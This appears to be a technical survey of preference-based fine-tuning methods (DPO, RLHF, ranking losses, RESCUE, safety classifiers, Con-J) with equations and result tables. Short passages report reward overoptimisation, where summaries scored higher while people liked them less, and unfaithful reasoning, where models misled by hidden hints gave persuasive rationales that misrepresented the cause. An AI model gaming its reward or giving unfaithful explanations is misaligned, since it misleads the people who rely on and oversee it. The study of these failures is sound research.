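A model can benefit from correction on its own outputs without any ranking. This method needs a stronger model, the teacher, to supply token probabilities. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that it works better when teacher and student reason in compatible ways. People can't supply a probability for every token, but they can say which of two finished answers they prefer.

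### Learning what to avoid

DPO and imitation of the chosen answers use the same preference pairs, but only DPO uses the rejected answers, so its advantage on the length tasks supports the third explanation. Tajwar and colleagues found the same advantage on two sets of general instructions, again with reward models as judges. In a toy problem with ten-token answers, they also trained with the imitation loss plus a term that lowered the probability of rejected answers. Adding this term greatly improved the results, which is more direct evidence because the rest of the method stayed the same.

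Imitating the chosen answers made the rejected ones more probable too, presumably because the two were similar. DPO widened the gap in probability between them. With a small Pythia model, it made both answers less probable, but with Mistral 7B it made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Tajwar and colleagues think this was because the answers in Mistral's pairs differed more, since they often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This fits the evidence that similar answers cause likelihood displacement.

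Using fresh samples and rejected answers together also worked better than using either alone. On the two tasks with the shortest answers, DPO on fresh samples ranked by the reward model beat both DPO on the original pairs and imitation of the best fresh samples.

Rejected answers don't help automatically, though. A method called SPIN treats the reference as the chosen answer and a sample from the model as the rejected one, so it needs no ranker. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that a simple version of SPIN, with a linear loss, makes the same average update as ordinary imitation. The reason is that lowering the log-probability of everything the model writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, has no effect on average:

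$$\sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Here ∇ is the gradient. The probabilities always add up to one, so their total can't change. Under this loss, the model can learn what to avoid from its own samples only if it has some sign that certain ones are worse than others.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of fresh samples and rejected answers by a common tendency. Suppose *q* is the ideal distribution over answers and *p* is the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and it has two versions:

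$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forward KL} &= \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \\
\text{reverse KL} &= \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forward version is very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the ideal distribution includes. Minimising it is called mass-covering (or mode-covering), because the model has to cover every good answer. The reverse version is large if the model often writes answers that the ideal distribution almost never includes. Minimising it is called mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on a few good answers and leave others out.

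Imitating a fixed set of selected answers minimises the forward KL divergence. Tajwar and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, and on-policy distillation usually minimises it too. DPO doesn't, but it also tends to move probability towards answers that are already likely.

The difference matters even if the model could match the ideal distribution perfectly, because training usually stops before it does. The table applies the paper's formulas for a single training step to two good answers and a bad one, with a learning rate of 1:

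| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Model's probability before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Change in raw score, forward KL | +0.15 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
| Change in raw score, reverse KL | +0.36 | +0.23 | −0.59 |
| Probability after, forward KL | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Probability after, reverse KL | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The forward step mostly raises B, which is furthest below its ideal probability. The reverse step mostly raises A, which the model already favours, and leaves less probability on the bad answer. The reverse step is better for someone who needs one good answer, but it makes the model's answers less varied. The calculation assumes each answer has its own adjustable score, which isn't true of a real model.

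### Can a better imitation loss do the same?

If mode-seeking is what matters, it might be possible to get it from references alone. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, started from the observation that imitation can be rewritten as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. For a reference *y*\*, the gradient of the imitation loss is:

$$\nabla L_{\text{imitation}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y)}\, \nabla \log p(y)\right]$$

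The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over samples from the model. The numerator is a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 for anything else. Dividing by *p*(*y*) makes the update very large when the model finds the reference improbable. Wu and colleagues cancel this factor by multiplying the loss at each token by the token's current probability. They call the result Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). Applied to the reference "I took a long walk", it changes how strongly training raises the raw score of each word:

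| | I | took | a | long | walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Push from imitation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Push from DFT | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Imitation pushes hardest to raise the probability of "long", the word that the model rated least likely, while DFT pushes least on that word. DFT therefore reinforces the parts of the reference that the model already rates as likely, rather than teaching the model to cover all of it. After DFT training, some tokens in the data were much more probable and others much less probable. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, had a milder form of this effect.

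Wu and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 100,000 problems with reference solutions. In a second experiment, the model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program checked the answers. The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

| Training | Source of the solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% |
| Imitation | References | 18.0% |
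| DFT | References | 31.6% |
| Imitation | The model's correct solutions | 24.0% |
| DPO | The model's correct and incorrect solutions | 23.2% |
| PPO | Fresh samples during training | 28.7% |
| GRPO | Fresh samples during training | 32.0% |
| DFT | The model's correct solutions | 35.4% |

Imitation worked better with the model's own correct solutions than with the references, which supports the second explanation. The results weaken the third explanation, because DPO also used incorrect solutions and still scored no higher than imitation of the correct ones. DFT, which used no incorrect solutions, scored higher than both. However, DPO might have scored higher with a different learning rate. Its rate was one-fiftieth of DFT's, and Xu and colleagues had found that DPO's accuracy on maths depends heavily on this setting.

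DFT replaces outside judgement with the model's own confidence, which helps only if that confidence is a good guide. On factual questions from the Natural Questions data set, ordinary imitation raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model gives a low probability to a fact it doesn't know, so DFT barely trains on it. A developer teaching new facts wants the large updates that hurt elsewhere.

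The connection between imitation and reinforcement learning is older than chat models. In 2020, Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, already described reinforcement learning as imitation of data that someone has improved. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for language models. Suppose *p*₀ is the distribution that produced a set of answers, and *R*(*y*) is 1 for the answers that a curator kept and 0 for the rest. Any positive number *z* is at least as large as 1 + log *z*, so the model's expected reward satisfies:

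$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\, R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\Bigl(1 + \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\Bigr) R(y)\right]$$

The left side is the goal of reinforcement learning. Apart from a constant, the right side is the goal of imitating the kept answers, so imitation raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact while the model still matches *p*₀, but loosens as the model moves away from it. For an answer that has become ten times as probable, the ratio on the left is 10 and the term on the right is only 3.3. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how Qin and Springenberg's remedy, iw-SFT, gives more weight to answers that have become more probable, within limits. With it, they reached 66.7% on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition.

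These results weaken the case for a ranking loss more than the case for comparing outputs. A curated data set already contains a judgement, because someone or something threw out the worse answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that without these negative examples, the model tends to stay close to the distribution that produced the data, so it can improve only so far before it needs new samples. Including negative examples removes this limit but can make training fail completely if nothing restrains their effect.

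### Becoming better than the references

If a model imitated human summaries perfectly, readers couldn't tell the two apart, so they would prefer the model's about half the time. A model trained on comparisons isn't limited to that level, because people can recognise a summary that is better than one they would have written.

Stiennon and colleagues showed that a model trained on comparisons can write summaries that people prefer to the human-written references. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train an imitation model further with RLHF. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still. Annotators gave 45% of its summaries the top score for overall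 quality, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an imitation model of the same size.

The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and the extra length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over imitation. After adjustment for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

The references weren't hard to beat, however. They were short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. On CNN/DailyMail, the annotators even preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The comparisons had taken thousands of hours of careful work, so Stiennon and colleagues couldn't also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for imitation. Their experiment is strong evidence that comparisons can take a model past its references, but it doesn't rule out that imitating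 better references could have done the same.

Selection can also improve what a model imitates. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model revised summaries in response to written human feedback, and a selection step picked the best revisions. A model trained on the selected revisions did about as well as human summaries, winning 51% of comparisons with them, while a model trained on the unrevised summaries won 44%. Each figure had a margin of error of about five points, but the model trained on revisions also won 57% of direct comparisons with the other model.

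Standard on-policy distillation also limits how far a student can improve, because the student's reward is highest when its probabilities exactly match the teacher's (*Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization*, 2026). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses two versions of the teacher, from before and after reinforcement learning. The change between them might point a student towards better answers even if the student is already stronger than the teacher.

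A learned judge can improve a model only up to a point. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised strongly against an early version of their reward model, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less even as their rewards kept rising.

### When judging is easier than writing

People may find it easier to judge a summary than to write one. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same can be true of what a neural network has to learn. They wanted to explain why developers get better results by training a reward model and then using it on fresh samples than by applying a loss such as DPO directly to the same preference pairs. Their argument has five steps:

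1. The preference pairs contain all the human judgement available. A reward model trained on them can lose some of this information but can't add to it, and neither can sampling from the language model.
2. If reward models and language models can express exactly the same preferences, and training finds the best solution at every stage, the two methods lead to the same model.
3. In many tasks, however, a rule for judging outputs is simpler than a rule for producing them. Swamy and colleagues call this a generation–verification gap.
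4. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A reward model can therefore learn to judge well from a limited number of pairs.
5. The second stage has to search only among language models that do best according to some simple judge. DPO on the original pairs searches among all of them and so needs more data.

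A maze illustrates the third step. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a model has to know the right direction at every junction to produce a route from any starting point.

The argument depends on the third and fourth steps, which won't hold for every task. Even where they hold, the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the pairs would then be enough to teach the model both how to judge outputs and how to write them.

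Swamy and colleagues tested the argument on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained two models with DPO, using the same starting model, settings and human preferences. The first trained on the original pairs. For the second, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. The second model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data. Almost tripling the number of posts used for the new pairs brought hardly any further gain, so more fresh samples alone don't explain the difference. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking summaries as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

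They then tried two tasks in which writing an output is little or no harder than judging one. The first was to summarise a post in two words, which is hardly more complicated than judging such a summary. The second stage added about one point at most on this task. This fits the argument, but a two-word summary may also leave less room for improvement of any kind.

In the other task, ROUGE-L measured quality as overlap with the human reference. A perfect judge would need to know every reference, and a model that knew the references could write them out. The second stage again brought no improvement. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. That caution is reasonable, because the result rests mainly on one summarisation data set and small models.

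Both methods used comparisons, so neither task is evidence against learning from them. The experiments explain why training a separate judge first can help. BRIO also ranked summaries by ROUGE but didn't have to learn a judge, so its gains most likely came from the order it gave to the model's own summaries.

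## Does ranking explained answers improve label prediction?

In label prediction, also called classification, a model may have only two or three possible outputs, and only one of them is right. Imitation already handles this case well, so a ranking loss adds little. If the model also writes an explanation before its label, there are far more possible outputs, and ranking can teach it more.

### Why bare labels leave little to rank

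Natural language inference is a typical task with three labels. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Suppose the right label is entailment. The table compares how hard two losses push the raw score of each label in one training step. The second is a logistic ranking loss like DPO's, but without a reference policy and with β = 1, applied to the pair "entailment over neutral":

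| Label | Probability | Push from imitation | Push from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.375 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.375 |
| Contradiction | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |

Imitating the gold label raises its raw score and lowers the raw scores of both wrong labels. The preference pair doesn't affect the raw score of "contradiction", so here the model learns less from the pair than from the gold label.

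With only two labels, the two losses are identical. If *p*(*y*⁺) and *p*(*y*⁻) add up to one, then:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\bigr) = -\log \frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^+) + p(y^-)} = -\log p(y^+)$$

The right-hand side is the imitation loss. DPO's β and reference policy change the size of the update on each example, but DPO still raises the probability of the correct label and lowers that of the wrong one. This is consistent with the tie between ranking and imitation that Askell and colleagues found on moral judgements.

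The argument no longer holds once the model writes an explanation *e* before the label. The probability of a label is then a sum over all the explanations that could lead to it:

$$p(\text{label} \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\; p(\text{label} \mid x, e)$$

Suppose the reference explanation has a probability of 0.01, other explanations that end in the right label have a total of 0.49, and those that end in a wrong label have a total of 0.50. If training doubled the probability of the reference and reduced all the others in proportion, the model would be right 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Real models generalise from one explanation to similar ones, so imitation does much better than this example suggests. Still, the imitation loss doesn't include the explanations that end in a wrong label, whereas a ranking loss can lower their probability directly.

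### Preference training on bare labels

Three recent studies trained models with DPO on pairs of one right and one wrong label. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, classified Indian examples of extreme speech as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by imitation on 3,156 examples and then with DPO on another 790, using the most probable wrong label as the rejected answer.

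*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two chat models on medical tasks. One task was to recognise descriptions of urinary tract infections. Two others were to decide whether messages from patients were urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

The table gives accuracy for the Quora task and F1 scores for the rest. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of a label that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

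| Task | Labels | Model | Imitation | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not | 2 | GPT-2 | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| Type of extreme speech | 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.695 | 0.684 |
| Urinary tract infection | 2 | Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | | Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Urgent or not | 2 | Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | | Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Physician or assistant | 2 | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
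| | | Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The first four rows fit the argument. On the Quora task, DPO without imitation reached 89.46%, also very close to the other results, which Feng and Yang attribute to the similarity of the two training signals. They ran each setting only once and don't treat the differences as significant. In the extreme speech study, DPO did not improve results even though it used 790 additional labelled examples.

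The results on the last two tasks are harder to explain. DPO clearly improved three of the four, although it only compared one label with the other. Savage and colleagues suggest that imitation strengthens simple word associations, while negative examples let a model recognise more complex patterns. But when there are only two labels, the gold answer already rules out the other one, so the negative example adds no information about the message.

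A more likely cause is that DPO trained the imitation model further, with a separate learning rate and number of steps. On the choice between physician and assistant, imitation had barely improved on the 0.55 that Llama 3 scored before fine-tuning, so there was still a lot to learn from the same labels. Savage and colleagues had trained the imitation model until its error on held-out data levelled off, so running it for longer with the same settings might not have closed the gap. The natural comparison would be a second round of imitation with new settings, which they didn't try.

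The same study included open-ended questions from medical exams, where the model had to name a diagnosis or treatment without seeing any options. On these questions, DPO raised accuracy from 28% to 36% for Llama 3 and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. The argument predicts this improvement, since a free answer can be wrong in many ways. DPO took two to four times as much computation as imitation.

Explanations don't always improve classification. Mahajan and Rangaswamy found that asking an untrained model for a justification before the label improved its predictions, but training it to imitate justifications and labels together worked less well than training it on labels alone. They point out that the loss then also depends on the justification. If a justification has 20 tokens and the label has one, most of the loss comes from the wording of the justification. They didn't apply DPO to justified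 answers, where ranking should help most.

### How RESCUE orders explained answers

In *RESCUE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea behind BRIO to explained labels. They trained Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI, a collection of almost 550,000 natural language inference examples with a human-written explanation for each label. The model learned to write a short explanation followed by a label.

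Each training example had five candidates: the human answer, three samples from Llama-2-7B and one answer from GPT-3.5. The paper illustrates them with a premise about kneeling people in "unusual striped clothing" and the hypothesis "Some people are wearing unusual clothing". Four of the candidates, two of them shortened here, were:

| Candidate | Explanation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Unusual clothing and striped clothing could be the same | Entailment (right) |
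| A | The hypothesis is a direct restatement of the premise | Entailment (right) |
| B | The kneeling is different than the standing | Contradiction |
| C | The kneeling is not specified | Neutral |

BRIO needs a full ordering, in which every candidate has its own rank. Wang and colleagues argue that even people can't agree on the order of similar answers, so they proposed partial orderings, which leave some candidates tied and compare only the clearer pairs. They tested three partial and two full orderings:

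| Ordering | Order in the example | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Human first | Human > A, B, C | 3 |
| Label first | Human, A > B, C | 4 |
| Human, then label | Human > A > B, C | 5 |
| Similarity to the human answer (full) | All four in order | 6 |
| GPT-3.5's ranking (full) | All four in order | 6 |

The label-first ordering needs only a gold label, so it could also use examples without a human-written explanation. The last ordering relied on GPT-3.5 to follow an instruction in the prompt to put candidates with the right label first.

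The total loss has the same form as BRIO's, with the human answer as the reference. Unlike BRIO's, its ranking term has no margin, so the better candidate only needs to score higher than the worse one.

### Accuracy with few and many examples

Wang and colleagues trained on small parts of the data, because in most specialised fields experts can annotate only a few thousand examples. Before training, Llama-2-7B was right 33.31% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and it answered "neutral" in 83% of cases. After training, the accuracies on 9,824 test examples were:

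| Training | 2,000 examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.45% | 85.56% | 87.33% | 87.94% |
| Similarity (full) | 81.01% | 86.69% | 86.53% | 86.38% |
| GPT-3.5's ranking (full) | 82.20% | 86.62% | 85.02% | 86.71% |
| Human first | 80.70% | 87.11% | 87.06% | 86.26% |
| Label first | 81.97% | 87.27% | 88.16% | 87.97% |
| Human, then label | 82.86% | 87.47% | 87.33% | 87.73% |

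Label-first ranking beat imitation by 4.5 points with 2,000 examples, 1.7 points with 5,000, and 0.03 points, or about three test questions, with 20,000. The paper reports only one accuracy for each setting, so differences of half a point could easily be chance, but the gain at 2,000 is much too large to be.

Part of that gain may come from the short training. The model saw each example once, in batches of 64, so 2,000 examples gave only about 31 updates. The imitation model may not have finished learning the task by then, while the ranking loss used five answers per example instead of one. Training the imitation model for a few more passes would test this. Another useful control would be to imitate the model's own answers that have the right label, which would add training text without ranking the answers.

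The table suggests that ranking helps when right labels always come above wrong ones, as they do in the two successful orderings. This differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' conclusion that partial orderings work better than full ones because they contain less noise. Human-first is a partial ordering, yet with 20,000 examples it did 1.7 points worse than imitation, about as badly as the full orderings. It pushes down model answers with the right label and doesn't separate them from answers with a wrong one. The study didn't test a full ordering that strictly followed the labels and used similarity only to break ties, which would show whether being partial is itself an advantage.

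An earlier version of *RRESCUE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) says that ranking errors limit performance when there is more data. This may explain why the gains disappeared for the orderings by similarity and GPT-3.5, but it can't easily explain the label-first results, because that ordering uses human labels. More likely, the model had already learned from 20,000 gold labels most of what it could learn from the comparisons.

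### The ranking weight and the candidates

RESCUE's accuracy was highest when the ranking loss had a weight between 0.01 and 0.1. BRIO's best weight was 100, but its length correction on CNN/DailyMail makes scores very small, so the weights aren't comparable. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), whose scores are closer in scale to RESCUE's, gives the two losses equal weight and reports worse results with weights of 10 and 100.

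Accuracy stopped rising at three or four candidates per example. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the ranking and the difficulty of comparing answers that differ in length and style. For the label-first ordering, a simpler reason may be that three or four candidates usually include both a right and a wrong label, and more pairs mostly repeat the same contrast.

Some examples may lack such a contrast, since a model that nearly always answers "neutral" produces few wrong answers when "neutral" is right. Wang and colleagues tried to add variety by "flipping" answers. GPT-4 rewrote an explanation to mean the opposite, and GPT-3.5 chose a matching label. For example, "The to-go packages may not be from lunch", labelled neutral, became "The to-go packages are likely from lunch", labelled entailment.

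With 2,000 examples, flipping raised the accuracy of every ordering by 3 to 6 points. Label-first ranking reached 87.12%, almost as high as imitation with 10,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the two orderings that use labels gained 0.6 and 0.3 points, while the other three lost between 0.3 and 1.3. Flipping can thus substitute for annotation when annotated data is very scarce, though some of the benefit may come from the knowledge of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

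Differences in length and style between sources also caused a problem. The human answers were on average ten tokens shorter than GPT-3.5's and used less common words, so their average log-probability per token was often lower. The ranking loss then had to make large changes just to put the human answers ahead. Wang and colleagues reduced these changes by dividing each human answer's log-probability by its length, and each model answer's log-probability by its length to the power of 0.85.

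Suppose a human answer has 12 tokens and a log-probability of −30, and a model's answer has 20 tokens and −40. With the ordinary length correction, the scores are −2.5 and −2.0, so the human answer ranks lower. With the changed exponent, the model's score falls to −3.1 and the human answer ranks higher before any training. This keeps training from focusing on differences in style. But the correction depends on who wrote an answer, not on its quality, so it also hides cases in which the model gives a good human answer too low a probability.

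### A reversed sign in the printed loss

The ranking loss printed in both versions of the paper doesn't match this description. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with *f* for the length-adjusted score, the printed loss and RRHF's ranking loss are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{RESCUE, as printed} &: \quad -\max\bigl(0,\; f(y^+) - f(y^-)\bigr) \\
\text{RRHF} &: \quad \max\bigl(0,\; f(y^-) - f(y^+)\bigr)
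\end{aligned}
$$

The two behave in opposite ways:

| Score of the better answer | Score of the worse answer | RRHF | RESCUE, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

RRHF's loss corrects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The loss printed in RESCUE would leave those pairs uncorrected and widen the gap in correctly ordered pairs without limit. Wang and colleagues write that human answers with low scores led to more parameter updates, which fits RRHF's version, so the sign is probably wrong only in the printed formula and not in the training. If the experiments did use the printed version, their results would be evidence for a different method.

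### Were the explained answers better?

Accuracy covers only the label, so Wang and colleagues also had an annotator compare whole answers to 100 test examples, judging both the label and the explanation. They used the most accurate version of each model, which for label-first ranking was the one with 10,000 training examples and for imitation the one with 20,000:

| Label-first ranking compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
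|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-2-7B | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Imitation | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| Ranking by similarity | 39 | 38 | 23 |
| Label-first ranking with flipped answers | 31 | 46 | 23 |

The ranking model's lead over the imitation model is weak evidence that it is better. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 35 would occur more than a fifth of the time. The result may also reflect one person's taste, since there was only one annotator. Still, the ranking model kept up with an imitation model trained on twice as many examples, which is mildly encouraging.

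Wang and colleagues attribute the result to annotation artefacts, unintended clues in a data set that reveal the right label. They cite Gururangan and colleagues (2018), who showed that the labels in this kind of data can often be worked out from the hypothesis alone. For instance, if most hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, a model can learn to look for that word and ignore the premise. It would then get many labels right without being able to explain them.

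In 2023, Wang and colleagues described artefacts only as a possible reason for imitation's high accuracy with more data. In the 2024 version they state more firmly that the imitation model often relied on artefacts, but their experiments don't test this. One test would be to hide the premise and see which model's accuracy falls further. It is also unclear why label-first ranking would discourage the shortcut, since it rewards any answer with the right label, including one the model reached by looking only at the hypothesis.

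### Answers from several documents

The second experiment in *RESCUE* used questions with short free answers, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The model received several Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. To produce candidates, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one passage at a time, the right one and four others, and counted a candidate as correct if it included the reference answer. They then trained the model on 1,000 questions with the label-first ranking loss alone and tested it on 665. The accuracy depended on where the right passage was:

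| Passages | Position of the right one | Untrained model | After ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | 45.64% | 44.88% |
| | Third | 34.19% | 42.44% |
| | Fifth | 43.05% | 53.43% |
| 10 | First | 46.41% | 35.72% |
| | Fifth | 27.17% | 33.43% |
| | Tenth | 42.95% | 55.11% |

Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points with five passages and 2.6 with ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that ranking helps the model identify the relevant information. But with ten passages, accuracy fell by almost 11 points when the right passage came first and rose by 12 when it came last. A model that had learned to recognise the right passage should not have done so much worse when that passage came first. In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues note that the trained model often copied from the last passage, which would explain both changes.

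This experiment also had no imitation model for comparison. Wang and colleagues left one out because nobody had written explanations for these questions, but they could have trained a model to imitate the candidates that contained the right answer. The results show an improvement over no training, but not whether ranking caused it.

### Explained labels in later classifiers

More recent classifiers use a similar idea to detect harmful requests and responses. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models to imitate reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote for about 127,000 labelled examples. The trained models then answered each example several times. When an example received both right and wrong labels, a right answer was paired with a wrong one for DPO, and pairs from examples with more wrong answers were given more weight.

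The largest version, with eight billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.811 at recognising harmful requests, compared with 0.780 for GPT-4o when it reasoned before answering. Ranking may not account for all of this lead, because the model had also learned to imitate a large set of explanations written for the task.

The method can only use examples on which the model's answers disagree. If the model is right with probability *q*, the chance that three independent answers include both a right and a wrong one is:

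$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3 = 3q(1-q)$$

This is 75% when *q* is 0.5, but only 27% when it is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.05. Comparisons therefore offer little on examples the model almost always or almost never solves.

Reinforcement learning has the same limit when it rewards each answer relative to others for the same input, as GRPO does. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) applied GRPO to models that label hateful or propagandistic memes and explain their choice. GRPO without prior imitation reached a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over all labels) of 0.75 on the hateful memes and only 0.33 on the propagandistic ones. Models that first learned by imitation did better on both, with two reaching 0.78 and 0.79 on the hateful memes.

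Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, built this limit into their training. Their safety classifier, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, answered each training example three times after a first round of imitation. They skipped examples with three right answers, used imitation with a written explanation for those with none, and applied DPO to the rest. In use, the classifier gives only labels, without an explanation, because writing one takes time. The average F1 scores over 17 test sets were:

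| Training | F1 without explanations in use |
|---|---|
| Imitation of labels only | 0.856 |
| Imitation of explanations and labels | 0.828 |
| Explanations for a random half of the examples | 0.840 |
| Explanations for all borderline cases and half of the rest | 0.860 |
| The last model, plus imitation on examples it always got wrong | 0.864 |
| The same, plus DPO on examples it sometimes got wrong | 0.878 |

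Including explanations in every training example lowered the score by 2.8 points, probably because the model learned to rely on text that it no longer wrote when it was used. DPO raised the score by 1.4 points, the largest gain of any single stage. The preference pairs contained explanations, but the model still improved when it wrote only labels.

Some of that gain only reversed an earlier loss. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the score had fallen from 0.936 to 0.867 during the second round of imitation, and DPO raised it to 0.929. DPO's training examples also differed from those used in the stage before it, so its larger gain may come partly from the choice of examples. Liu, Miao and colleagues could have measured how much the comparison itself contributed by training another copy of the model to imitate the right answers from the same preference pairs.

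## Does ranking improve the rationale, or only the label?

RESCUE's label-first ranking put answers with the right label above answers with a wrong one, and later safety classifiers did the same. The rationale, the explanation a model writes to support its label, does not affect that order. This training has often improved both labels and rationales, but rationales improved less and not in every respect. There is much less evidence on whether rationales now describe more accurately how a model reaches its labels.

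### A right label with a wrong argument

Suppose the premise is "A man in a red jacket is skiing down a mountain" and the hypothesis is "The man is outdoors". The right label is entailment, and a model writes two answers:

| Answer | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | People wear red clothes outdoors | Entailment (right) |
| B | Mountain slopes are outdoors, so he must be outside | Neutral (wrong) |

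Ranking by label makes A the chosen answer and B the rejected one, although only B has a sound argument. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of a part for the rationale *e* and a part for the label that follows it. A ranking loss therefore widens this gap:

$$\bigl[\ell(e_A) - \ell(e_B)\bigr] + \bigl[\ell(\text{entailment} \mid e_A) - \ell(\text{neutral} \mid e_B)\bigr]$$

Only B's label needs correcting, but the loss also falls if the model gives more probability to the remark about red clothes and less to the remark about mountain slopes.

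Such pairs may be a minority. Suppose 60% of a model's rationales are sound and lead to the right label, and the other 40% are followed by a random label. Then 18% of correctly labelled answers have an unsound rationale if there are three possible labels, 25% if there are two, and close to zero if the answer is a free number. Every wrong label in this example follows an unsound rationale, so ranking by label would still favour sound rationales on average.

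A rationale can be sound without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what actually produced the label. A model could pick "entailment" because of an annotation artefact, such as the general word "outdoors" in the hypothesis, and still give B's argument as its rationale. The label would be right and a reader would find the argument convincing, but the rationale would be unfaithful. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) cites a case in which wrong hints hidden in a prompt's metadata led models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change correct answers to incorrect ones, with persuasive reasoning that misrepresented the cause. Label accuracy, how good the rationale seems to readers, and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

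### Con-J, a judge that explains its verdicts

LLM judges are especially likely to reach the right verdict by luck, since a judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called Con-J from the chat model Qwen2-7B. It reads a question with two answers, writes a rationale and names the better answer. For each question, the original chat model wrote eight judgements, and Ye and colleagues paired those that matched the human preference with those that didn't. They also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it argue for that answer. This produced a pair even when all eight verdicts agreed.

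They trained Con-J on these pairs with DPO and a very small imitation term. The table shows how often its verdicts matched human preferences:

| Training | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitation of right judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| DPO, without the hinted pairs | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| DPO, with the hinted pairs | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

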